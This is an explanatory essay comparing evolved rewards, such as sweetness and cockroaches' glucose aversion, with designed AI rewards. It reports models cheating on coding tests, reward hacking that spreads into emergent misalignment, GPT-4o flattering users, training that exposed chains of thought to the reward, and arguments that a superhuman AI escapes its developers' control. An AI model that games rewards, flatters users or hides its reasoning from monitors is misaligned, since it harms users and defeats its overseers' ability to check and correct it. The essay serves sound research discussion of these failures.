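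Sober had already drawn a distinction that provides a reply. He described a toy that contains balls of several sizes above a series of sieves. Only the smallest balls can fall all the way to the bottom, and all of them happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, because those are the ones that get through, but selection *for* smallness, because size is what lets them through. The distinction doesn't depend on the toy having a mind, because the small balls would still fall through if someone painted them red.

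Sweetness is like the colour of the balls. A tasteless source of energy would still have fed an animal that ate it, whereas sweetness without energy would not, so selection favoured eating sweet things for their energy. Fodor objected that claims about what would have happened need support from either a mind or general laws of selection, and he thought biology had no such laws. But ordinary facts about metabolism seem to be enough to support these claims. A body can burn glucose but not saccharin, which was true even before anyone made saccharin.

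Sober's distinction doesn't remove all the vagueness. It works when one property contributes to reproductive success and the other merely accompanies it. Sugar and energy aren't related that way, because sugar contributes by supplying energy.

### Are a designer's intentions any clearer?

Fodor's argument assumes that a breeder or designer has something definite in mind, and often she does. If a kitchen robot sweeps up a half-finished jigsaw puzzle, its designer can say that she didn't want that, even though she had never thought about jigsaws. But if someone has scattered rose petals on the floor for an anniversary, the designer, who wanted a clean floor, may have no view on whether the petals make it dirty.

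Dennett describes a similar case, adapted from Hilary Putnam. A tribe has a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a different explosive gas, and they call it glug. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about whether they are mistaken. Once they learn some chemistry, they will have to decide how to use the word, but their decision won't reveal what they meant before. In the same way, the designer's answer about the petals might be a new decision rather than a report of an old intention.

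In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) recalls that as an amateur baseball umpire he once signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe", and afterwards could not say which he had meant. He settled on "safe" because he had more practice at speaking than at hand signals, but anyone else could have reasoned the same way.

He also argues that inventors don't have the final say about what their inventions are for. His best example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins had the same size and weight for many years. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts a quarter-balboa. Once a Panamanian company has chosen the machine for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter is the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. OpenAI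 did something similar when it used a boat-racing score meant for human players as an agent's only reward.

Designers' intentions can be vague, and other people's purposes can replace them. Engineers on the same team may also want different things, with one caring about tidiness and another about germs. But a designer can be asked about a new situation, whereas natural selection can't be asked what an animal should do about diet soda. Someone can describe the petals to the designer before the robot encounters any, and her answer can guide the robot from then on, even if she has only just made up her mind.

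### Did selection have a target at all?

Using fitness as the standard for an evolved reward assumes at least that selection consistently favours fitness. The writer Kaj Sotala questioned this assumption in an online essay about evolution and AI, arguing that selection acts on particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

Sotala's example is a moth breeder who likes pale moths. She has 100 moths, each with two copies of a gene for colour. Of these 200 copies, 120 are the pale version and 80 are the dark version. She breeds all 36 of the palest moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 darkest. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones, or 45 for each original pale copy and 32.5 for each dark one. The pale version has the higher fitness, but the breeder was aiming for pale moths,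 and it would be odd to say that she was aiming for fitness. The numbers measure how strongly her choices favoured pale moths. Sotala points out that the calculation is the same if birds do the choosing.

In nature, selection can also reverse which trait it favours. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria make both a toxin and an antidote to it, which helps them while their rivals are vulnerable. Once only bacteria with the antidote are left, those that stop making the toxin save energy and do better. When the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and once bacteria have lost it, a toxin producer can invade again.

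Selection can lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that grow trunks can shade their neighbours and replace them, but once every plant is a tree, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did. If a reward is judged by fitness, then fitness has to mean doing better than rivals rather than doing well overall.

Sotala concluded that humans were selected to want many things, including sex, children and art, and that they still want them. Someone who has no children because she prefers other things is still acting on evolved desires, so he doesn't think she has departed from what selection favoured. (Whether this tells us anything about the behaviour of AI is a separate question.)

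One reader agreed that calling fitness the objective is loose shorthand, but thought the changing traits mattered less than Sotala claimed, because winning at Go also takes different tactics against different opponents while the aim stays the same. Sotala answered that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is rewarded for winning throughout its training, while the bacteria are selected first for making a toxin and then for not making it. Another reader wondered how Sotala's account could make a false prediction, since any trait that has spread counts as one that selection favoured.

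The sharpest challenge was that a man who donates to sperm banks can have hundreds of children with little effort, yet very few men try. If fitness is the standard, almost every man falls far short of it. Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection could not have favoured donating to them.

The two sides agree about most of the facts. The favoured colour changed when the soot arrived, but in both periods carriers of the colour that spread left more young. That relation is stable enough for this report to use fitness as a common measure, but it doesn't follow that selection is steering towards anything.

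Hamidi and Deacon (2025) make a similar distinction in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. Some learning algorithms use an objective to work out which way to change next, but natural selection has no such guide. Variation arises at random, and organisms only have to meet what Hamidi and Deacon call a minimal criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce. Many very different organisms can meet it, which helps to explain how one simple criterion could lead to flight, vision and hearing. But this criterion leaves out competition. In the berry example, the animals without the sweet taste also survived and bred, but those with it left more offspring.

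Someone who says an evolved reward has failed therefore needs to say by which measure. A man's lack of interest in sperm banks greatly reduces his fitness, but no evolved drive is malfunctioning, because none evolved to make men donate.

### The same rewards with a designer

One can see what an author's intentions add by keeping the rewards the same and changing only the author. A participant in an online discussion of AI did this by imagining a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn, then chooses their rewards one by one. She makes injuries painful so people will avoid them. She puts a sugar detector on the tongue and makes sweet food rewarding, especially when people are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts a few settings, and then leaves the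 humans alone.

When Ev returns, people are drinking cola and exploring imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house. Some take drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them. She could hardly have predicted this in detail, although with hindsight, perhaps she should have foreseen some of it.

These people have the same bodies and desires as we do, so saccharin tastes the same to them and too much sugar does them the same harm. But it now makes sense to say that Ev made a mistake, because she had an objective and could have compared a proposed reward with it on the savannah, before anyone was born. If she had made people enjoy a berry that she wrongly believed to be nutritious, the reward would have been misspecified from the first day. A taste that arises by mutation has no function at first, so it can't yet fail at one. We could also blame Ev for carelessness and ask her what she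 would have wanted people to do about cola.

Even Ev would not remain sole author of her humans' rewards. Her humans have children, and their genes mutate, so selection would begin to act on the rewards she gave them. After enough generations, a taste might persist for a reason she never thought of. It could then be judged by both her intention and its selected-effect function, and it could meet one standard while failing the other.

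Dennett had described a similar world, in which foresighted engineers had long been secretly helping natural selection. If they hid their work well, biologists might never detect it, and all the biologists he asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure sign. A Martian biologist might suspect a breeder after seeing a laying hen neglect its eggs. But she might also wrongly conclude that a barn swallow was somebody's pet, because it likes to nest in buildings. So the difference between a designer's mistake and an evolved mismatch lies in the animal's history and may not show in the animal at all.

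### Whose standard counts?

Suppose the sleeper's robot abandons her capsule to work on something else for a hundred years. It has failed by her standard, but it may be doing very well by its own. Dennett thinks people are in much the same position with respect to their genes. We would not exist if our bodies had not helped genes to spread, but we can ignore this and decide for ourselves what to live for.

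Rolls (2017), in *Evolution of the Emotional Brain*, suggests that humans, and perhaps some other primates, can reason through a plan of many steps. This lets them put off or reject a gene-specified reward for the sake of goals that are better for the individual than for the genes. A couple might use contraception, for example, because they want to travel. In Rolls's view, reasoning competes with the brain systems that pursue gene-specified rewards, and the outcome is partly a matter of chance.

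The origin of the individual's goals is less clear. Someone who refuses a cake to protect her health may be trying to avoid pain later, and genes made pain unpleasant too. She is then still weighing one evolved reward against another, as Sotala would say. But her standard differs from fitness, because selection set the strength of each desire by its average effect on descendants, while she can weigh her desires by how she wants her own life to go.

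An artificial agent can also acquire a standard that differs from its designer's intentions. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that training can produce functions in machines, much as Dretske thought learning does in animals. He also thinks reinforcement learning can produce a system that acts towards goals, because it favours outputs for what they lead to later, while supervised learning corrects single answers and so only improves each answer.

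If training creates functions, those functions can conflict with what the designer wanted. Training kept the cleaning robot's habit of covering its lens because the habit earned the point. By the standard that training created, the robot is working properly when it covers its lens, although its designer wanted a clean floor. Training kept the other robot's habit of driving to the fridge because that led it to the mess. If the mess is under the table instead, this habit fails by both the designer's standard and the one that training created.

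A function of this kind explains why a habit exists and what would count as its failing, but it doesn't show that the robot is worse off when the habit fails, so it is not the same as an interest. The designer can therefore correct the robot by her own standard without obviously wronging it. The case of a person is different. A woman who chooses not to have children may leave no copies of her genes, but it would be strange to tell her that her life had gone wrong for that reason.

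## How is a reward corrected once it goes wrong?

A designer can correct a reward by editing it, but an evolved reward changes only when animals with a different one leave more offspring. Researchers have recorded this change in cockroaches, some of which now avoid glucose after people began putting it in poisoned bait. By comparison, OpenAI made two corrections after training rewards had made language models talk about goblins and flatter their users.

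### Cockroaches that find glucose bitter

The German cockroach lives only in and around buildings, where people have long tried to poison it. *Glucose aversion* (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2024) describes the commercial baits that appeared in the mid-1980s as easy to use and highly effective. Manufacturers mixed an insecticide with sugars that cockroaches like, typically glucose and fructose. Young cockroaches must eat to grow and adults must eat to reproduce, so the poison reached insects of every age.

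Within a few years, some baits began to fail. In 1989 researchers collected cockroaches in Florida that refused to eat a bait, although their bodies had no special resistance to its insecticide. According to the review *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences*, these insects were rejecting the glucose in the bait.

A cockroach tastes food with tiny hairs on its mouthparts, each containing several nerve cells. One cell responds to sugars and makes the insect eat, while another responds to bitter substances such as caffeine and makes it stop. In *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal recorded these cells' activity. In ordinary cockroaches, glucose excited the sweet cell but not the bitter one. In glucose-averse cockroaches, it excited both, and the sweet cell responded more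 weakly than usual. Fructose and caffeine had the same effects in both groups. In an earlier experiment, injecting glucose into the insects' bodies did not change how either group fed, so the averse insects were rejecting glucose because it tasted bad, not because it made them ill.

Breeding experiments suggest that a single major gene causes the aversion to glucose. When researchers crossed purebred glucose-averse cockroaches with purebred ordinary ones, all the offspring avoided glucose. When they crossed those offspring with each other, three quarters of the next generation avoided it. Cockroaches with two copies of the variant are about ten times as sensitive to glucose as those with one.

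The variant changes a primary reinforcer, and each insect's learning then builds on it. Cockroaches like the smell of chocolate without training. But averse cockroaches that encountered this smell with glucose learned to avoid it and remembered for at least three days. Ordinary cockroaches learned to like a smell more if it came with glucose. Wada-Katsumata and Schal suggest that an averse cockroach could learn to avoid the smell of one bait and then stay away from a similar-smelling bait that contains no glucose.

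Wada-Katsumata and colleagues also tested 19 field populations and found averse cockroaches in seven of them. The share of averse insects ranged from 0.5% in a population from Moscow to 30% in one from Puerto Rico.

Nobody knows where the variant came from, and it may be older than the baits. Jules Silverman and Mary Ross suggested in 1994 that the cockroach's ancestors might have evolved it as a defence against toxic plant chemicals that contain glucose. They also found that populations tended to avoid bait only if they had a history of baiting. So the baits probably made the variant common, even if it arose before them. If it did, we can learn little from the case about how long a useful mutation takes to appear.

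The change was also in a sensor. Bitter tastes deterred cockroaches before the baits arrived and still do, but glucose now triggers the cell that detects bitterness. This is like replacing the kitchen robot's camera without changing its scoring code. It still counts as a change of reward, because taste determines what rewards the insect, and glucose now punishes it. But it doesn't show that selection could as easily change how a brain weighs food against danger.

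### From rare to common in four generations

How fast such a variant spreads depends on how many ordinary insects the bait kills. Suppose that the variant makes up 1% of all copies of the gene and that a single copy is enough to make a cockroach avoid the bait. Suppose also that 90% of averse insects survive to breed, compared with 30% of ordinary ones. If $p$ is the variant's frequency and the insects mate at random, a fraction $(1-p)^2$ of them have no copy. The frequency in the next generation is then

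$$p' = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,[1-(1-p)^2] + 0.3\,(1-p)^2}$$

The numerator represents the copies of the variant that survive, and the denominator is the population's average survival rate. When $p$ is 0.01, this gives 0.009 / 0.312, so the variant rises from 1% to about 2.9% in one generation. Over the next three generations, it reaches 7.8%, 18% and 33%. By then, 55% of the cockroaches have at least one copy and avoid the bait.

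A laboratory strain descended from the Florida cockroaches went through about 150 generations between 1989 and 2020, or nearly five a year. At that rate, four generations would take about ten months. But the survival rates in this example are invented, and real insects with only one copy of the variant tolerate more glucose. More of them would probably eat the bait and die, so the variant would spread more slowly at first.

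The change is fast because so many insects die. Out of 10,000 cockroaches in the first generation, about 6,900 would die before breeding. The taste for red berries, which gave its carriers only 10% more offspring, took 49 generations to become common. In a species with 25-year generations, that would be more than 1,200 years.

### A bitter wedding gift

The aversion saves cockroaches from the bait but interferes with their mating. A courting male raises his wings to expose a sugary secretion on his back. The female climbs on to eat it, which gives him a few seconds to grasp her. The secretion contains maltose, which enzymes in her saliva quickly break down into glucose. In *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022) found that a female with the aversion accepts the first taste, but the secretion turns bitter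 in her mouth and she often climbs off before he can grasp her.

When the researchers put pairs together for a day, about 50% of averse females mated with ordinary males, compared with about 70% of ordinary females. They then added fructose to the males' secretion. Averse females fed for longer and mated more often, which confirms that taste was the obstacle. (An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had found that averse females mated equally often with both kinds of male, so the effect may depend on the conditions.)

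A rough calculation shows why the variant could still spread. With bait present, an averse female has a 90% chance of surviving and then a 50% chance of mating with an ordinary male, so she has a 45% chance of doing both. An ordinary female has a 30% chance of surviving and then a 70% chance of mating, or 21% overall. If there is no bait and 90% of both groups survive, the averse female still has a 45% chance, but the ordinary female has a 63% chance.

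Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, tested what happens without bait. They fed 48 caged populations, each a mix of ordinary and sugar-rejecting cockroaches, one of four diets with or without added sugars. After 12 months, ordinary cockroaches were more common than expected on every diet. Rejecting sugar, which had corrected the reward when there was bait, was now a disadvantage, and selection was reversing it.

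Where the baits remain, selection can also reduce the side effect. *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy* (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal, 2023) compared ordinary males with males from the Florida strain, which the laboratory had kept exposing to glucose bait. The Florida males' secretion contained one fifth as much glucose and 2.5 times as much maltotriose, a sugar that saliva breaks down more slowly. These males also grasped averse females within 2.2 seconds, while ordinary males took more than 3.

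To see whether the aversion gene itself caused these changes, the researchers interbred the two strains for several generations and then separated the offspring by whether they accepted glucose. Males from the two groups had similar secretions and similar success with averse females. The researchers conclude that the males' new traits evolved separately from the gene, in response to what averse females would accept. This is plausible, but they compared strains collected 42 years apart, so some of the differences could be older than the baits. It is also unclear whether males outside the laboratory have changed in the same way.

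### Removing the goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Both had become more common, but OpenAI writes that their frequency did not look especially alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and the company traced the habit to the reward for sounding nerdy.

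In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. In training, it removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out examples that contained creature words. Identifying these words required some judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the personality, although it does not say by how much. This fall shows the effect of withdrawing the personality, but it can't show whether removing the reward worked, because the removal affects only later training.

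GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found out why its models mentioned goblins so often. Employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, immediately noticed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction discouraging it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins, so the model presumably still has the habit.

### Four days of flattery

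A correction can be much faster if an earlier version is available. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an update that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made GPT-4o too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had introduced an extra reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

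The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night, which reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A cockroach population also keeps something like an earlier version, because many averse insects still carry one ordinary copy of the gene. If the baits disappear, that copy can become common again, but only over several generations, whereas OpenAI could restore its old model without that delay.

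| | Cockroaches and glucose | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| What signals the error | Insects that like glucose die | Users complain or staff notice something odd |
| Time to correct it | About ten months in the calculation, after the variant reaches 1% | Four days for flattery; about four months to trace the goblins |
| Who bears the cost | Insects with the old taste, then averse females that fail to mate | Users of the faulty model |
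| Side effects | Nothing can foresee them | Staff can test for them, but may miss them |
| An agent that has already learned | Selection can't alter it | Staff can instruct it, retrain it or withdraw it |

OpenAI's corrections were faster than the one in the cockroach calculation, but fixing the goblin problem took surprisingly long. Most of the delay came before anyone edited a reward, while the company was deciding whether the problem mattered and looking for its cause.

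A bad reward also harms different parties in the two cases. A cockroach with an outdated taste is usually harmed by its own error, and its death is part of the correction. The flattering model's bad advice harmed its users rather than the model, although they had not chosen the reward, and OpenAI had to learn about the problem from them before it could act.

### Changing an agent that has already learned

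Correcting a reward does not necessarily correct an agent that learned from it. The kitchen robot learned that covering its lens was worth 1, while starting to sweep a large mess was worth 0.81. Suppose the designer changes the rule so that covering the lens ends the run with a reward of 0. If the robot is still learning at a rate of 0.5, its next attempt lowers the estimate for covering the lens from 1 to 0.5. This is below the 0.81 for sweeping, so the robot goes back to cleaning after one run. But if the designer had turned off learning before changing the rule, the estimate would stay at 1 and the robot would keep covering its lens.

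A language model that has finished training is more like the second robot. Taking away the nerdiness reward could not remove a habit that GPT-5.5 already had. Developers can train the model further, return to an older one, or tell the model what to avoid.

Instructions are quick to give, but they may work only partly. *Section 4a*, an online digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on coding problems that have no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them without a warning and on 20.0% when instructed not to. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, the rate fell less, from 45.0% to 37.5%.

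Developers can also change the instructions used during training, which may prevent a side effect of reward hacking but leaves the faulty reward in place. In this side effect, called emergent misalignment, a model that learns to cheat its reward starts to behave badly in other situations too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment scores rose when models began to hack their rewards, but not in models that never learned to hack. Models trained with instructions that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour had scores very close to those of models that never learned to hack.

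The researchers also tried to teach a model the same idea by training it on documents written for this purpose. The model then expressed the idea much more often, even when the researchers argued against it, and described its own hacking more favourably, but the training did not prevent the wider misalignment. So even designers who know what they want a model to believe may have to find out by experiment how to teach it, because the method can change the result.

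Natural selection cannot give a living animal a new inborn taste. An ordinary cockroach that has learned to follow the smell of a glucose bait will keep its taste for glucose until it dies. If any of its offspring are averse to glucose, they start without its habits and learn their own from the new reward.

### Faults that cost the agent nothing

OpenAI could correct the goblins simply because its designers didn't want them, even though they had often earned the model a higher reward. Natural selection acts only on faults that affect fitness, so it won't make a sweet tooth that causes diabetes at 65 rarer if fitness is unchanged. A designer could object to the same sweet tooth after seeing a single patient.

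But selection has the advantage that nobody has to notice the fault. Bait killed the cockroaches that liked glucose long before researchers found the change in the insects' nerve cells, and biologists still don't know which molecular change causes the aversion to glucose. Designers have to detect a problem before they can correct it, and trial and error before release catches only the problems that show up in their tests.

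According to OpenAI, its evaluations of the flattering model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and launched the update. Selection based only on the user trial would have favoured the flattering model. OpenAI later promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the measurements looked good.

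Some faults could remain hidden even when every answer looks right. A model might write good code to help the user or to earn a high score, and the difference would matter only when these aims conflicted. OpenAI has developed a test that creates such a conflict by using training documents to teach a model that its grader prefers one style of code, while the user or the company's leadership prefers another. If the model follows the grader, this suggests it is seeking reward rather than trying to do what those people want.

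Developers can also look for hidden faults by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But if the reward depends on this text, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable instead of reasoning that reveals a problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during training. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process when it found that earlier error.

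## Do humans' departures from fitness predict how designed agents will behave?

When developers can't tell from a model's answers what it is aiming at, they have to look for other evidence. Many writers on AI safety have turned to human evolution, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that increased fitness.
2. The humans it produced mostly pursue other things, such as good food, sex and friendship. Many use contraception, although they know where children come from.
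3. Training an AI model resembles natural selection, because it keeps whatever changes improve a score.
4. A model trained on a reward may therefore end up pursuing something other than its author's standard.

The "may" in the last step could mean anything from "conceivably" to "almost certainly". One example can show that something is possible, but showing how likely it is takes much more evidence.

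*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave an early and cautious version of this argument. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well by an objective it contains. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is also a search, through the possible settings of a neural network's weights. Most of the networks it finds are more like bottle caps, but it might find one that is itself an optimizer. There would then be two objectives, the one the programmers gave to the training process and the one the network uses to choose its plans. Nobody writes the network's objective, and the training process keeps any objective that led to good results during training.

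Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze. In training every door is red, so an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward. The two would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. The imagined agent would fail in the same way as the cleaning robot that learned to drive to the fridge.

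Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from outside computing. A plant carries out responses that selection has favoured, but a human brain makes plans, and few people plan around how common their gene variants will be in the population. They suggest that a decision not to have children may show that the brain's objective differs from evolution's. In a footnote they call this "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

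Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), they argue that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, extends the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", with the example of a squirrel.

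A squirrel buries nuts because it feels compelled to, probably without knowing that winter is coming. A squirrel that understood winter and wanted only descendants might do better, for instance by choosing hiding places it could remember. But squirrels had to survive winters long before any could have had a brain capable of such planning, and the compulsion was much easier for selection to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training likewise tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves a model's behaviour at the time. They think the developers of a superhuman AI built this way are in the position of natural selection rather than of engineers, and they expect the AI to pursue things that look pointless to people, with human extinction as a side effect.

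### What corresponds to what?

People who cite evolution often merge two comparisons. One, the whole-training comparison, matches natural selection with the entire process of training a model. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an online essay, illustrates it with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. One algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and a learning algorithm edits the first to make it play better. Natural selection similarly edits the brain's algorithm through the genome. Fitness then corresponds to the reward, and a person's desires correspond to the goals of a trained agent.

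The reward-circuit comparison matches a designed reward to the reward circuits that genes build, and an agent's goals to the values a person picks up. A participant in the online discussion *natural selection vs gradient descent* gives a reason to prefer this comparison. People chose gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. They also chose the network's structure and starting weights. Selection determined the equivalents for brains, so gradient descent seems to be the counterpart of the brain's learning rule, not of selection.

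| | Whole-training comparison | Reward-circuit comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the training method | Natural selection | The brain's way of learning |
| Counterpart of the designed reward | Fitness | Inborn rewards, such as sweetness |
| Counterpart of the agent's goals | A person's desires | The values a person has learned |
| What contraception illustrates | Goal misgeneralisation | Misspecification |

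The last row matters most for the argument. In the whole-training comparison, a couple who use contraception are like the robot that drives to the fridge, because the process that shaped them favoured one thing and they competently pursue another. In the reward-circuit comparison, the couple get their inborn reward in full, so they are like the robot that covers its lens, and the fault lies in the reward.

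In the reward-circuit comparison, goal misgeneralisation would mean that a person's learned values lead them away from their inborn rewards. A novelist might refuse a drug that would give her months of intense pleasure because she wants to finish her book. Her choice departs from what her reward circuits favour, but few people would call it a failure. So this comparison is less alarming, although a designed agent might still depart from its reward in ways its designer dislikes.

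### One step of selection, a billion steps of learning

Natural selection changes genomes, and it can't directly train a brain. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, builds the most detailed objection to the whole-training comparison on this fact. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working.)

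Selection slightly shifts the mix of genes after a generation of animals is born, learns and dies. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a human brain makes two changes a second for 20 years, which is about 1.2 billion steps of learning for each step of selection. An animal's learning is lost when it dies, and selection can't intervene while a young animal is learning something that will lower its fitness.

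Human culture reduced this loss by passing some of what each generation learned to the next. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning is passed on, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, and he sees no similar supply of wasted learning that AI developers could start using.

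Pope argues that to repeat what selection did, a developer would have to build a learner whose reward leaves out the developer's aims, give it billions of times more training than the outer process gets, and let it run without supervision. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from this, because none of them would use landmines.

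Pope also rejects the usual description of modern humans as trained by selection on the savannah and then released into cities, because a person born in a city does all her learning there. In the kitchen robot example, she is more like a new robot trained in a new kitchen with the same reward code than a trained robot moved to that kitchen. Goal misgeneralisation is a fault of the moved robot, so modern humans' behaviour reveals little about what a trained agent does when its surroundings change.

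Pope's objection is that selection changes the genome, whereas gradient descent changes the network that will act. Defenders of the analogy sometimes reply that the two processes are mathematically related, because under simplifying assumptions, making many small random changes and keeping the better ones moves a system in about the same direction as a step of gradient descent. This doesn't answer Pope, whose objection concerns what gets changed.

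A better reply is that language models pick up new information during a conversation without any change to their weights. One could compare the weights to a genome and the conversation to a lifetime, which would restore two levels. The comparison is loose, though, because a model's weights already hold most of what it knows, while a genome contains almost nothing that an adult has learned.

Despite Pope's objection, the human case illustrates how a reward can outlast the conditions that made it useful, since people born into a world of cola still learn from an inherited taste for sugar. Designers also reuse rewards, but a reward that no longer suits its conditions is a problem of misspecification, not of goal misgeneralisation. Pope thinks lifetime learning is a better guide to AI than evolution is, but he adds that being better than evolution is a very low bar.

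### Have humans failed by selection's measure?

Humans are one of the most numerous large animals on Earth, despite using contraception. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. He compares this success to AI that made human life enormously better. The counterpart of an AI disaster, he argues, would be a species that became too clever to reproduce and died out. He adds that if such extinctions were common, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species.

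A commenter on Cannell's essay objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose each animal has one parent, as in the berry example, and carriers of a gene always have 10% more surviving young than non-carriers, but the gene makes life harder for everyone as it spreads. When half the population carries it, non-carriers might average 0.85 surviving young and carriers 0.935. Both groups would shrink, but carriers would make up a growing share of the population. Once every animal carries the gene, the average might be 0.77, and the population would then fall by 23% each generation. Selection was therefore not favouring a large population, or even the population's survival.

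Cannell answered that populations have evolved defences against such genes, and that humans score well by any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure hardly matters. The commenter replied that far more selection happens among genes within a species than between species. If that is right, treating a large human population as the target of selection means choosing the target after seeing the result.

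Cannell asks whether the outcome scored well, while the commenter asks whether people aim at what selection favoured. A designer might care more about the outcome. She could reasonably be satisfied if the kitchen robot kept the floor spotless, even if it only wanted to hear the swish of its brush.

She would also want to know whether the good results would last. *A lot of people want kids*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that in humans they probably won't, because people have used each new technology to get more of what they like, including sex without children. The essay imagines a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. If it proved safe and cheap, most parents would eventually want it, which suggests that they care about their children but not about their genes. But selection acts on traits that pass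 from parent to child, however the body stores them, so children who passed on their parents' traits without DNA might still count as a success.

Falling birth rates are more ordinary evidence. One of Cannell's readers expects selection to reverse the decline, because people who want larger families will leave more descendants who share that wish. This could well happen, but without the heavy losses that changed the cockroaches so quickly, it would take many generations, and technology changes faster than that.

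The absence of ruins is weak evidence too. Humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology, so even if most such species stopped reproducing, Earth might never have had another one to leave ruins. Cannell also acknowledges that people could not ask the question if their ancestors had died out.

Some standard examples of humans departing from fitness are doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares use the sweetener sucralose to show how hard it would have been to predict what people would end up liking. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that eating too much sugar makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility. On this view, someone who switches to sucralose is moving closer to fitness, so contraception is the better example.

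### Minds that had no idea of fitness

For nearly all of human evolution, nobody could have wanted to maximise fitness because nobody had the concept. Genes could link pleasure to a sweet taste because the tongue already had sensors for it, but they could not link pleasure to an idea that the brain did not contain. Selection's failure to make people value fitness is therefore unsurprising, and the same failure may not occur in a language model, because developers train it on a vast amount of text about what people want before they train it with rewards.

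Yudkowsky and Soares accept the historical part of this argument. They also explain the human taste for junk food by pointing out that our ancestors had to eat before they were clever enough to understand nutrition. But they expect AI models to pass through a similar stage, in which training builds shallow drives that the models keep as they become cleverer.

They also argue that having the right concept may not be enough. A model can understand both "do what really helps this person" and "do what makes this person say it helped". If people's ratings decide the reward, both aims fit the training data, and nothing in the data favours the first. *If Anyone Builds It* cites flattery as evidence that models have learned to chase approval. But OpenAI's reward for good user ratings itself favoured flattery to some extent, so this example doesn't show that a model given a correct reward would learn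 the wrong aim.

People who learn about evolutionary fitness don't usually decide to have as many children as possible. So an agent can understand the standard that shaped it without adopting it. A designer therefore can't count on a clever model to correct itself once it works out what she meant.

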